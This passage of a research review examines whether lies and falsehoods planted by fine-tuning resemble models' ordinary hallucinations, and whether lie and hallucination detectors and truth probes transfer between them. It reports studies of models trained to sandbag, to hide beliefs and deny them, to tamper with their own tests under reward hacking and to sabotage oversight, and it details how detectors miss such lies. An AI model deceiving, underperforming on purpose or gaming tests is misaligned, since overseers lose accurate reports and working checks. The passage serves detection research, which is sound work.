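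### Lies on other subjects

Training on false data can lead models to give malicious advice. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also makes them lie more. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong answers in coding, mathematics and medicine, then tested it on parts of Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark.

On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. MASK counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts the model's own neutral answer, so the lower scores can't simply reflect lost knowledge. Training on wrong mathematics did not, however, reduce honesty on the part about disinformation.

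Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model's final output contradicts its belief and its written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses, which was 26.9% without fine-tuning.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

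Severe errors did more damage in mathematics and medicine, while subtle errors did more in code, so these results don't settle the disagreement about subtlety. Judging by the percentages, the benchmark seems to have fewer than 200 scenarios, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

Small amounts of bad data sometimes had a large effect. When Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset at a ratio of 1%, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama, relative to the original models. On DeceptionBench, Llama showed no clear increase in deception until the ratio reached 30%. These differences make it hard to give a general threshold.

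### Playing a character

A model can also state falsehoods because it is playing somebody who believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, it compared false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an aether, with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

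For persona training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions answered in character. For character training, they used DPO to make answers that fit a written description of the character more likely, then fine-tuned the model on descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by training the model on bad medical advice.

The researchers measured changes in the model's beliefs with a truth probe, on a scale where an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. They also wrote false claims into the model's responses, then challenged the model or asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

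| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona training changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true. But many of the training questions asked about the character's identity, opinions or memories, and didn't call for a false claim about the world. Persona training is therefore a mild test of what happens when a model learns to contradict what it represents as true.

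The probe scores are also not strictly comparable. The first two rows concern outdated beliefs, while the third concerns denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The figure for character training is the difference in probe score between claims the character would accept and claims they would reject, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where Sturgeon and colleagues measured emergent misalignment, this difference was +0.201, which closes about half of the gap.

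Training on 7,049 examples each produced a change of +0.17 for one character and +0.44 for a misaligned model. So emergent misalignment probably has the larger effect, but its size is uncertain because another test with the same number of bad-advice examples gave +0.28.

The medical advice contained no denials of atrocities, so the shift towards denying them is a side effect. The shift was also selective, as scores for false statements about neutral facts rose by only 0.01 in Llama, though the misaligned model often defended those statements too. A model that defends a falsehood may therefore not believe it more strongly than before.

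### Has the truth direction moved?

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that a truth probe uses to separate true statements from false ones, and a probe fitted to the original model may then misclassify statements in the fine-tuned one. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted new probes after training and compared their directions with the old ones using cosine similarity, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

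| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Layer | Cosine with original direction | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Persona | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Character | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |

The paper contrasts 0.58 for emergent misalignment with 0.97 for persona training, and takes the difference as a hint that misalignment reshapes the model's worldview. But those figures come from different layers. At layer 56, persona training also causes a noticeable rotation, and character training causes a larger one than emergent misalignment does, so a large rotation is not specific to misalignment.

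Ordinary training rotates such directions too. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied the probes unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. These angles concern harmfulness rather than truth, so they give only a loose baseline. By that baseline, the rotation from persona training is unremarkable, while the other two rotations are large.

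An angle can also be misleading because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probe directions a and b using

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on a probe's decisions, and this formula gives them little weight. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other. The ordinary cosine explained 56%. A cosine of 0.58 could therefore accompany either a serious loss of accuracy or almost none.

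The original directions seem to remain useful after emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama 3.3 70B model's MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model raised the score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the honesty direction had not rotated, because steering along an old direction still has a substantial effect along a new one if the angle between them is 55°. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, the old truth probe also still worked, and it gave a larger change for atrocity denial than the new one (+0.48 against +0.29).

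*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes separated honest from dishonest conditions better after models were fine-tuned on incorrect responses, with AUROC rising by 0.162 to 0.275 across five models. The paper cautions that the probes may be detecting traces of fine-tuning rather than honesty.

### Which effects occur without planted falsehoods?

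Ordinary hallucination is not known to come with broad misalignment. GPT-4o invents facts as other chatbots do, but it scored close to zero on the OpenAI team's misalignment test. A model that guesses a birthday has no stored date for its answer to contradict, and one that repeats a misconception may believe it. A failure of recall is more like trained falsehood, because the model has the right answer stored. But no one has shown that such failures involve the conflict that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe, or that they make a model malicious.

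Training on naturally occurring errors may not have the effect either. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect mathematics answers written by people and on vulnerable code from public repositories. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent, and training on good human data had similar results. Among models that remained coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The toxic persona feature was not very active after training on human data.

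GPT-4o could presumably have solved many of those mathematics problems, so if training a model to contradict its beliefs were enough to cause misalignment, one might have expected more misalignment. The result fits the idea that the model learns what sort of speaker it is imitating, since people who make mathematical mistakes are usually sincere. The evidence is weak, however, because the models became incoherent after five or ten training steps, which left little time for any other effect to appear.

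Lying that spreads from one task to another likely has a spontaneous counterpart. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat if the grader has a flaw. The OpenAI team examined a version of their reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests for its own code and attempted this about 80% of the time by the end of training. Compared with a model trained under a stricter grader, it more often sabotaged oversight and gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. However, the model that tampered with tests still scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

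External testers had seen similar false confidence about tools in a pre-release version of o3, which nobody had deliberately trained to behave this way. They suspected that reward hacking was partly responsible. Invented facts did not follow the same pattern. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of cheating made up more answers about events that happened after its training data ended, but the o3-mini model did not.

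Training on user feedback may also make a model more deceptive. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations with an AI therapist and trained Llama on the ones that users rated highly. Deception on DeceptionBench was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, and 36.5% when all the users were biased. The difference between the first two figures is around five scenarios. The result with all biased users is more convincing, but that setup is far less realistic.

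Models that were not trained on planted falsehoods can also represent some lies differently from others. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a chat model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Standard post-training had apparently made the model's representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other lies. A changed truth direction is therefore not unique to models trained to say what they still represent as false.

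Training a model on falsehoods may be most closely linked to hallucination through the speaker the model imitates. Simhi and colleagues made models get known facts wrong by opening the prompt with a story about a weak student. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues proposed that models sometimes give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one because the context suggests a speaker who would get it wrong. Fine-tuning on falsehoods could be a lasting version of the same effect. But a prompt about a weak student mostly makes the model answer less accurately, while fine-tuning on false arithmetic can make it give malicious advice. Emergent misalignment of this kind can also arise without deliberate training on wrong answers, from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, according to a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite.

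Developers might also cause it by accident when they update a model. A true report of a changed law contradicts what the model learned earlier, so training on it may be much like training on a planted falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this risk but did not test genuine updates. They also excluded events after the model's training data ended, because the model had no beliefs about them to contradict. If conflict with belief is what makes a model malicious, training on such events should produce the guesses and interference seen in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kaplan and colleagues, but not malice.

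## Do detectors built on one kind of falsehood work on the other?

If induced and spontaneous falsehoods look the same inside a model, a detector fitted to one should catch the other. Several of the studies below come close to testing this, but none fits a detector to falsehoods produced by fine-tuning and then tries it on a model's ordinary errors. They do show that detectors often fail on a new kind of falsehood even when both kinds have the same origin. So a detector fitted to induced falsehoods could miss spontaneous ones for reasons other than the difference in origin.

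### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues fitted detectors to prompted lies and tested them on trained ones. Three of them use a model's activations or output probabilities. The Apollo probe, from earlier work, is a linear probe that averages its scores over the tokens of an answer. Did-You-Lie (DYL), a new method, applies a probe to the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third, which follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, detects lies from a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie.

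The test of prompted lying used trivia questions the model could answer correctly, with 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. The fine-tuned models lied about themselves instead. One acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied having it, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
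|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Some of this drop comes from the thresholds. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its AUROC is 0.75. The team had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses, which did not work well for the new lies. Changing the threshold can change the results considerably even on familiar data. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent threshold error in the code released with the original Apollo probe, the share of lies the probe caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

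A rotated truth direction can't be the whole explanation either, because the team fitted new detectors to each fine-tuned model instead of reusing ones fitted before fine-tuning. They trained each detector on prompted lies from the same model.

The larger problem is that the comparison changes both how the model came to lie and what it lies about. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt describing the secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain their failure on the fine-tuned versions. DYL scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its drop, at least for this secret.

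Another of the fine-tuned models invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. This induced hallucination resembles the made-up references that chatbots produce without being trained to. But the detectors are tested on the model's denial when it is asked whether it deliberately fabricates citations. They aren't applied to the invented citations, which would have been closer to a test of hallucination.

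The trained lies also come from prompted ones. To make each model, the team wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected responses under that prompt, edited them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on them with the prompt removed. Lies that arise in other ways, such as from a flawed reward, could differ more from prompted lies than these do.

### Is the model lying at all?

If a model makes a false statement without believing it to be false, a lie detector is right not to flag it, but a test that labels the statement a lie counts this as a miss. For three of the seven families of model organisms that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of those teams had written that its models probably didn't think of themselves as deliberately underperforming.

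Other families came with more evidence. In one, a model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. The hints suggest that it has worked out the word, but it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word. In the best-supported family, models act on a belief about the user's gender. Even in this family, a model trained to treat users as female assumed they were male in 23% of cases when Cooney and colleagues asked new questions in which gender mattered.

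Asking the models about themselves isn't conclusive, because researchers have built many of them from Llama 3.3 70B, which is prone to falsely reporting hidden behaviours. Without any extra training, it did so for four behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues built their own 13 models from reasoning models and kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The models that underperformed in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. A model could answer some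 of these questions without using the belief, so even a perfect model organism would score below 100%.

This procedure is partly circular, as Smith and colleagues point out. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, in this case reading the model's reasoning. A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro reads both the transcript and the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected using that same reasoning.

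Researchers can reduce the problem by establishing the belief one way and testing the detector another way, as this study did for the three detectors in the table. They can't use this approach to estimate how often a detector misses lies that no available method can verify.

Plain factual errors are easier to label because researchers can compare the answer with the known fact. They have no such check on whether a model "really" believes that a user is female.

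### Lies with the same origin

Detectors also struggle with lies that don't come from fine-tuning. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, from eight families of models that they had not trained to lie. Some prompts put the model under pressure, for instance by making it the spokesperson for a family with a criminal scandal. Others threatened to shut it down if it played chess too well, or had a user express a mistaken opinion. In one setting, the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. By this report's definitions, the examples range from prompted lies to something close to spontaneous ones.

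The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter, training on half of the lie types and holding out the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than asking the original model. Adding more varied lies to the training data didn't help.

Whether a detector worked on another kind of falsehood depended largely on how similar the two situations looked. A detector trained on models that denied having a text-based ability worked well on models that underperformed at chess, since both involved a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

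These labels also have problems. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them with full information about each case. In one setting, examples had taught the model that a star marked the correct option. The model then chose starred wrong answers and justified them without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues note that whatever produces the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, the explanation is made up in ignorance, and there is no lie for a detector to find.

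*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) includes both prompted and trained lies, and also found that detectors that work on one type often fail on the other. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many of its settings. Some of its labels are also doubtful. In one setting, a model's wrong answer about a dangerous subject in a harmful context counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in a harmless context. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key, and its results conflicted with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, so some supposed lies may be correct answers.

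Prompting a large model works much better. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B whether a transcript contained a lie, its AUROC was 0.98–0.99. But many of the transcripts include a clue to why the model might lie, such as a threat or a user's opinion. There is no such clue when a model gives a wrong birthday, so this result may be weak evidence of how well prompting detects ordinary hallucinations.

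### What lie probes respond to

If the lies in a probe's training data all follow an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer questions as the default assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

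Another test checked whether probes track truth or compliance with instructions. The model receives the question "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct answer that ignores the instruction, "(13)", and a false answer that follows it, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth rather than compliance should score "(13)" higher. The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value well below 0.5 means the probe usually rates the false answer as more truthful.

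| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (DYL) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
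| True and false facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score respectably in the first column. Two of these four fall below chance when the prompt is no longer helpful, and all four score wrong answers that follow the instructions above right answers that don't. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions to which the instructed answer is false, so that the probe can't use compliance as a shortcut. Its perfect score in the last column is partly a result of that design. Its other two scores are more impressive because the characters were not in its training data.

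Most spontaneous falsehoods comply with the user's request. For example, a user asks for a date, and the model gives a wrong one in the right format. A probe that treats compliance as a sign of honesty would tend to classify such an answer as honest. So would a probe that mistakes likely text for true text, which was another weakness in several of the earlier probes. This is an inference, because the study left out every question that the default assistant got wrong. It left them out because it was testing whether a probe could recover knowledge that the model had.

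Other shortcuts may remain after the known ones are removed. On Gemma 4 31B, DYL was almost perfect in the test above and in two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something else about the characters must have affected its scores.

### From one set of hallucinations to another

Hallucination detectors have much the same trouble, even when all the errors are spontaneous. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) used RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which people have marked claims that the supplied material doesn't support. The models had answered questions, summarised news, and described businesses from structured data, and had not been asked to make mistakes.

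A leading detector that uses a model's internals had an AUROC of 0.73–0.75 on responses by Llama 2 7B. Dubanowska and colleagues got 0.71 with a rule that flagged only business descriptions, and flagged all of them. The model had hallucinated in 86% of those descriptions and in about half of the other responses, so recognising the task was enough to nearly match the detector's score. A linear probe on the activations classified without error whether the prompt contained structured data.

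They then applied five detectors fitted or tuned on RAGTruth to the same model's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. If detectors can fail this badly when moved from one set of ordinary errors to another, an equally bad result between induced and ordinary errors would be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues' neurons did work across different sets of short factual questions, which suggests a fair comparison should at least keep the type of task the same.

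Errors that researchers request seem much easier to detect. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4.1 model continue news articles, sometimes faithfully and sometimes with a plausible detail that the article didn't support. A separate model read the article and the continuation, and a linear probe on its activations classified the continuation. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.97 on one set of articles and 0.99 on another. A probe trained on one set worked almost as well on the other.

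However, the same instructions produced the errors in both sets, so the probe may have partly learned what text looks like when a model is told to insert an unsupported detail. The probe scored 0.75 on short stories ending in a logical contradiction, though those errors were subtler as well as produced differently. O'Neill and colleagues also report that steering a text-generating model along the probe's direction raised or lowered how often it hallucinated. This suggests that the direction is related to unrequested errors, but steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if that direction is poor at detecting individual errors.

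Fine-tuning can also change how detectable ordinary errors are, even when the training answers are correct. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on each of three question sets and fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.81 to 0.85–0.86. On Natural Questions, AUROC fell for all three models, and on the third set the results were mixed.

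Detectors that compare several sampled answers to the same question improved more consistently, by up to 14 points on average for one detector and model. Accuracy rose by a few points at most. The fine-tuned models' answers varied less in length, which probably made real disagreements between samples easier to detect. So if errors become easier to detect after training on false data, the falsehoods may not be the cause.

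Comparing samples should also expose DeepSeek-V3's changing birthday guesses but pass the cake model's consistent answer.

### A direction for hallucination

One line of work connects prompted falsehoods with fine-tuned ones more successfully. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. For hallucination, they used system prompts that encouraged the model to make things up and others that discouraged it. They then computed the direction as the difference between the average activations over responses that showed the trait and over responses that didn't.

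They then fine-tuned models on datasets designed to produce one of the traits, and on others that contained errors in fields such as medicine and mathematics. Models that moved further along a trait's direction during fine-tuning showed that trait more strongly afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 across the traits and models.

A direction found with prompts thus predicted the effects of training, whereas most of the lie detectors did badly on trained lies. But predicting these effects was an easier task, because each data point is a whole model, and one can predict that a model will hallucinate more than another without identifying which of its answers are false. The fine-tuned models hallucinated without being prompted to, but training had still induced their errors. The correlation can't show whether the direction would pick out an ordinary model's wrong answers.

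### Injected errors, real errors and false alarms

The best example of a detector trained on artificial errors and tested on natural ones comes from peer review. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors, such as a wrong number or a claim that the paper never made, into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to detect these errors in reviews from one conference. For the test on natural errors, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from another conference, without seeing the detector's output, and found 20 that contained a false or unsupported claim about the paper.

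The detector flagged all 20. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch is 83–100%. It also wrongly flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews (22.1%), so only 20 of its 272 flags (7.4%) were correct.

This low figure is mostly a result of how rare the errors are. If π is the share of reviews with an error, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of sound reviews that it flags, then

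share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With t = 1 and f = 0.221, 82% of the flags are right if half of the reviews contain an error, as in a typical balanced test. At the real rate of 1.7%, only 7.4% are right. For half of the flags to be right at that rate, the detector could flag no more than about 1.8% of the sound reviews. Many of the detector studies above report AUROC or balanced accuracy, neither of which depends on how common the falsehoods are, so a detector can score well on them even if most of its flags would be wrong in real use.

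The false-alarm rate also seems to have risen on real data. In a balanced test on injected errors from the second conference, the detector's accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 13% of sound reviews. Some false alarms arose because reviewers repeated a paper's own exaggerated claims, which looked like the reviewers' inventions. When experts inspected 200 of the detector's flags in a larger collection of reviews, they confirmed 11.

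Training on injected errors may not have helped the detector much in finding real ones. The same model caught 19 of the 20 with 337 false alarms before this training, and all 20 with 252 false alarms after it. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, caught 17 with three false alarms. The fine-tuned detector could still be useful for a first pass, since it cuts the number of reviews to check from 1,161 to 272.

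*HalluPeer* is encouraging for detectors that compare a text with its source. But people made the natural errors in this test, and a language model reviewing the same papers might make different ones. The detector also uses only text, so the result doesn't show whether injected and natural errors look alike in a model's activations.

### The pairs these studies leave out

Most existing tests use only induced or only spontaneous falsehoods. None of the studies in this report measures any of the following pairs.

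| Detector fitted to | Missing test | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted beliefs | Misconceptions from pretraining | Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe, tested on other implanted claims |
| Trained lies | Lies by a model under pressure, without such training | Cooney and colleagues' test in the opposite direction, from prompted lies |
| Side-effect falsehoods | The same model's errors before fine-tuning | Gao and colleagues' neurons, tested on several sets of ordinary errors |
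| Ordinary guesses and failures of recall | Side-effect falsehoods | Hu, Zhang and colleagues' probes, fitted again after fine-tuning |

In the first two rows, both kinds of falsehood should involve the same state in the model, so a detector's failure to transfer would be fairly informative about the effect of fine-tuning. In the last two rows, the result would depend on the mixture of errors. A detector fitted to guesses might catch new guesses about unfamiliar people but miss an error where interference led the model to place a well-known city in the wrong country.

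Ying and colleagues partially tested spontaneous lies in their work on sycophancy. They did not train their probes on lies produced by fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether those lies would have been better or worse training data.

Ordinary truth probes classify most implanted false claims as true. If they also classify a model's spontaneous misconceptions as true, that shared failure could be a sign that the two kinds of false belief are similar.

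## What does narrow fine-tuning leave behind that ordinary training does not?

A detector that works on induced falsehoods may be responding to the fine-tuning rather than to the falsehood. Narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training in at least three ways that could cause this. It leaves most of the model's behaviour unspecified, it makes the training topic unusually prominent inside the model, and what it teaches may be fragile.

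### Unspecified behaviour, salience and fragility

Training corrects only the behaviour that raises the loss on the training data. Pretraining covers nearly every kind of text, and commercial developers then fine-tune on a broad mixture of tasks, so strange behaviour on most topics raises the loss and is corrected. A model fine-tuned only on data about cakes could start behaving strangely when asked about loans, and the fine-tuning would not correct it.

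Emergent misalignment may partly result from this gap. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used matched datasets, which isolate the effect of falsity, but the harm might still disappear if the same false facts were a small part of a broad mixture. Experiments on only narrow data therefore probably overstate how far the effects of a falsehood spread.

The second difference is salience, which can make a model bring up an implanted fact too often. In an informal analysis, researchers decoded the intermediate activations of models with implanted facts into words and found the facts there before anyone had asked a relevant question. A natural misconception, such as one about knuckles, presumably stays inactive until someone mentions the subject. If so, implanted claims are easier to find than natural ones, and tests on implanted claims overstate how well detection methods work.

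There is less evidence that narrowly trained behaviour is fragile, meaning that it survives a change of context less well and carries over less to related tasks. One small comparison comes from work on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy version, the behaviour was more fragile when it came from fine-tuning than when the model had learned it from scratch. One of the researchers guessed that experiments on fine-tuned models underestimate by a factor of 2 to 10 how many examples are needed to undo such behaviour.

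If induced falsehoods are fragile, remedies tested on them would look more effective than they are against spontaneous ones. Dang and colleagues largely reversed the errors that their fine-tuning had caused as a side effect by finishing with training on a small set of known facts. Errors learned throughout pretraining might be harder to reverse. But implanted beliefs are not always fragile. Those that Slocum and colleagues implanted about political events survived a debate, while the one about gravity failed as soon as the model had to criticise it.

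Narrow experiments can still be useful if researchers understand a mechanism well enough to work out whether it depends on narrow data. In *subliminal learning*, for example, a model picks up another model's preferences from apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. A theory of why this happens predicts that, under certain conditions, it would also happen in other kinds of training. The best candidate for such a theory of side-effect falsehoods is Kaplan and colleagues' equation, in which interference depends on how similar two subjects are and not on how narrow the dataset is.

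Some deployed models are also narrowly tuned. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models on their own data, and even the fine-tuning that produces a general chatbot is much narrower than pretraining. A company that trains a chatbot on its product manuals should expect the artefacts of narrow training in that chatbot. Salience may also be realistic for some lies, since a future model scheming against its developers might represent the scheme even during unrelated tasks. This seems less likely for an honest mistake about a founding date.

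### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues measured how prominent the training topic becomes by comparing 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. Twenty had been taught false facts with synthetic documents. Six were misaligned after training on bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

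The team ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

This average, δ, contained some information about the training topic, even though the text had nothing to do with that topic. Two methods were used to convert δ into words. The *logit lens* passes it through the part of the model that normally turns the last layer's activations into a choice of next token. *Patchscope* inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to name whatever the inserted activation represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of organism.

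They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. When they asked a cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a "Cake Baking Method".

To check that they were not reading too much into the words, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 without telling it what the models had been trained on. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it identified at least the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for only 30% of the organisms, so the trace is a better guide to the topic than to what the model learned about it.

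Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues found similar traces with a different method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). A *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one dictionary of features for two models, and their version favours features that differ between the models. Across ten organisms, the effects of fine-tuning were typically concentrated in one or two features. For a model that had learned the false result of the Kansas vote, the strongest feature responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout", which a true report of the vote would also contain.

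A trace of the topic can still distort a truth probe's results, depending on whether the comparison is within one model or between models. A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, each score changes by w·δ, whether the statement is true or false. The AUROC within the fine-tuned model is therefore unaffected by the shift, but a threshold set on the original model may be wrong.

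If the false statements come from the fine-tuned model and the true ones from the original, however, the probe could separate them perfectly by detecting δ, without any information about truth. It could also rely on δ within a single model if δ is larger on the trained topic and all the false statements concern that topic. Slocum and colleagues' implanted true claims guard against the second problem.

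Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad training on conversations, and a partly readable one after training on a specialised subject. For narrow training on false facts, the agent did about as well in a harder comparison, where δ was measured from the pretrained base model and so also included all the changes that had turned the model into an assistant.

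They suspect overfitting. Every document in the set mentions cakes, so the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = h_after − P(h_after − h_before)

where P projects a vector onto the direction of δ. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace is overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, but replacing other directions did about as much damage.

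If overfitting is the cause, mixing in unrelated text should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples substantially weakened the trace, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Belief in the false facts also weakened, though much less in the Qwen and Gemma models than in Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer false documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

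### The same behaviour from seven kinds of training

When a change in training weakens both the belief and its trace, a detector may fail because there is less to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held behaviour roughly constant to address this problem. They trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One family learned eight false facts about cakes, including that bakers should put a cake in the freezer straight from the oven. A second family learned to favour Italian food, and a third learned to mention submarines in military contexts.

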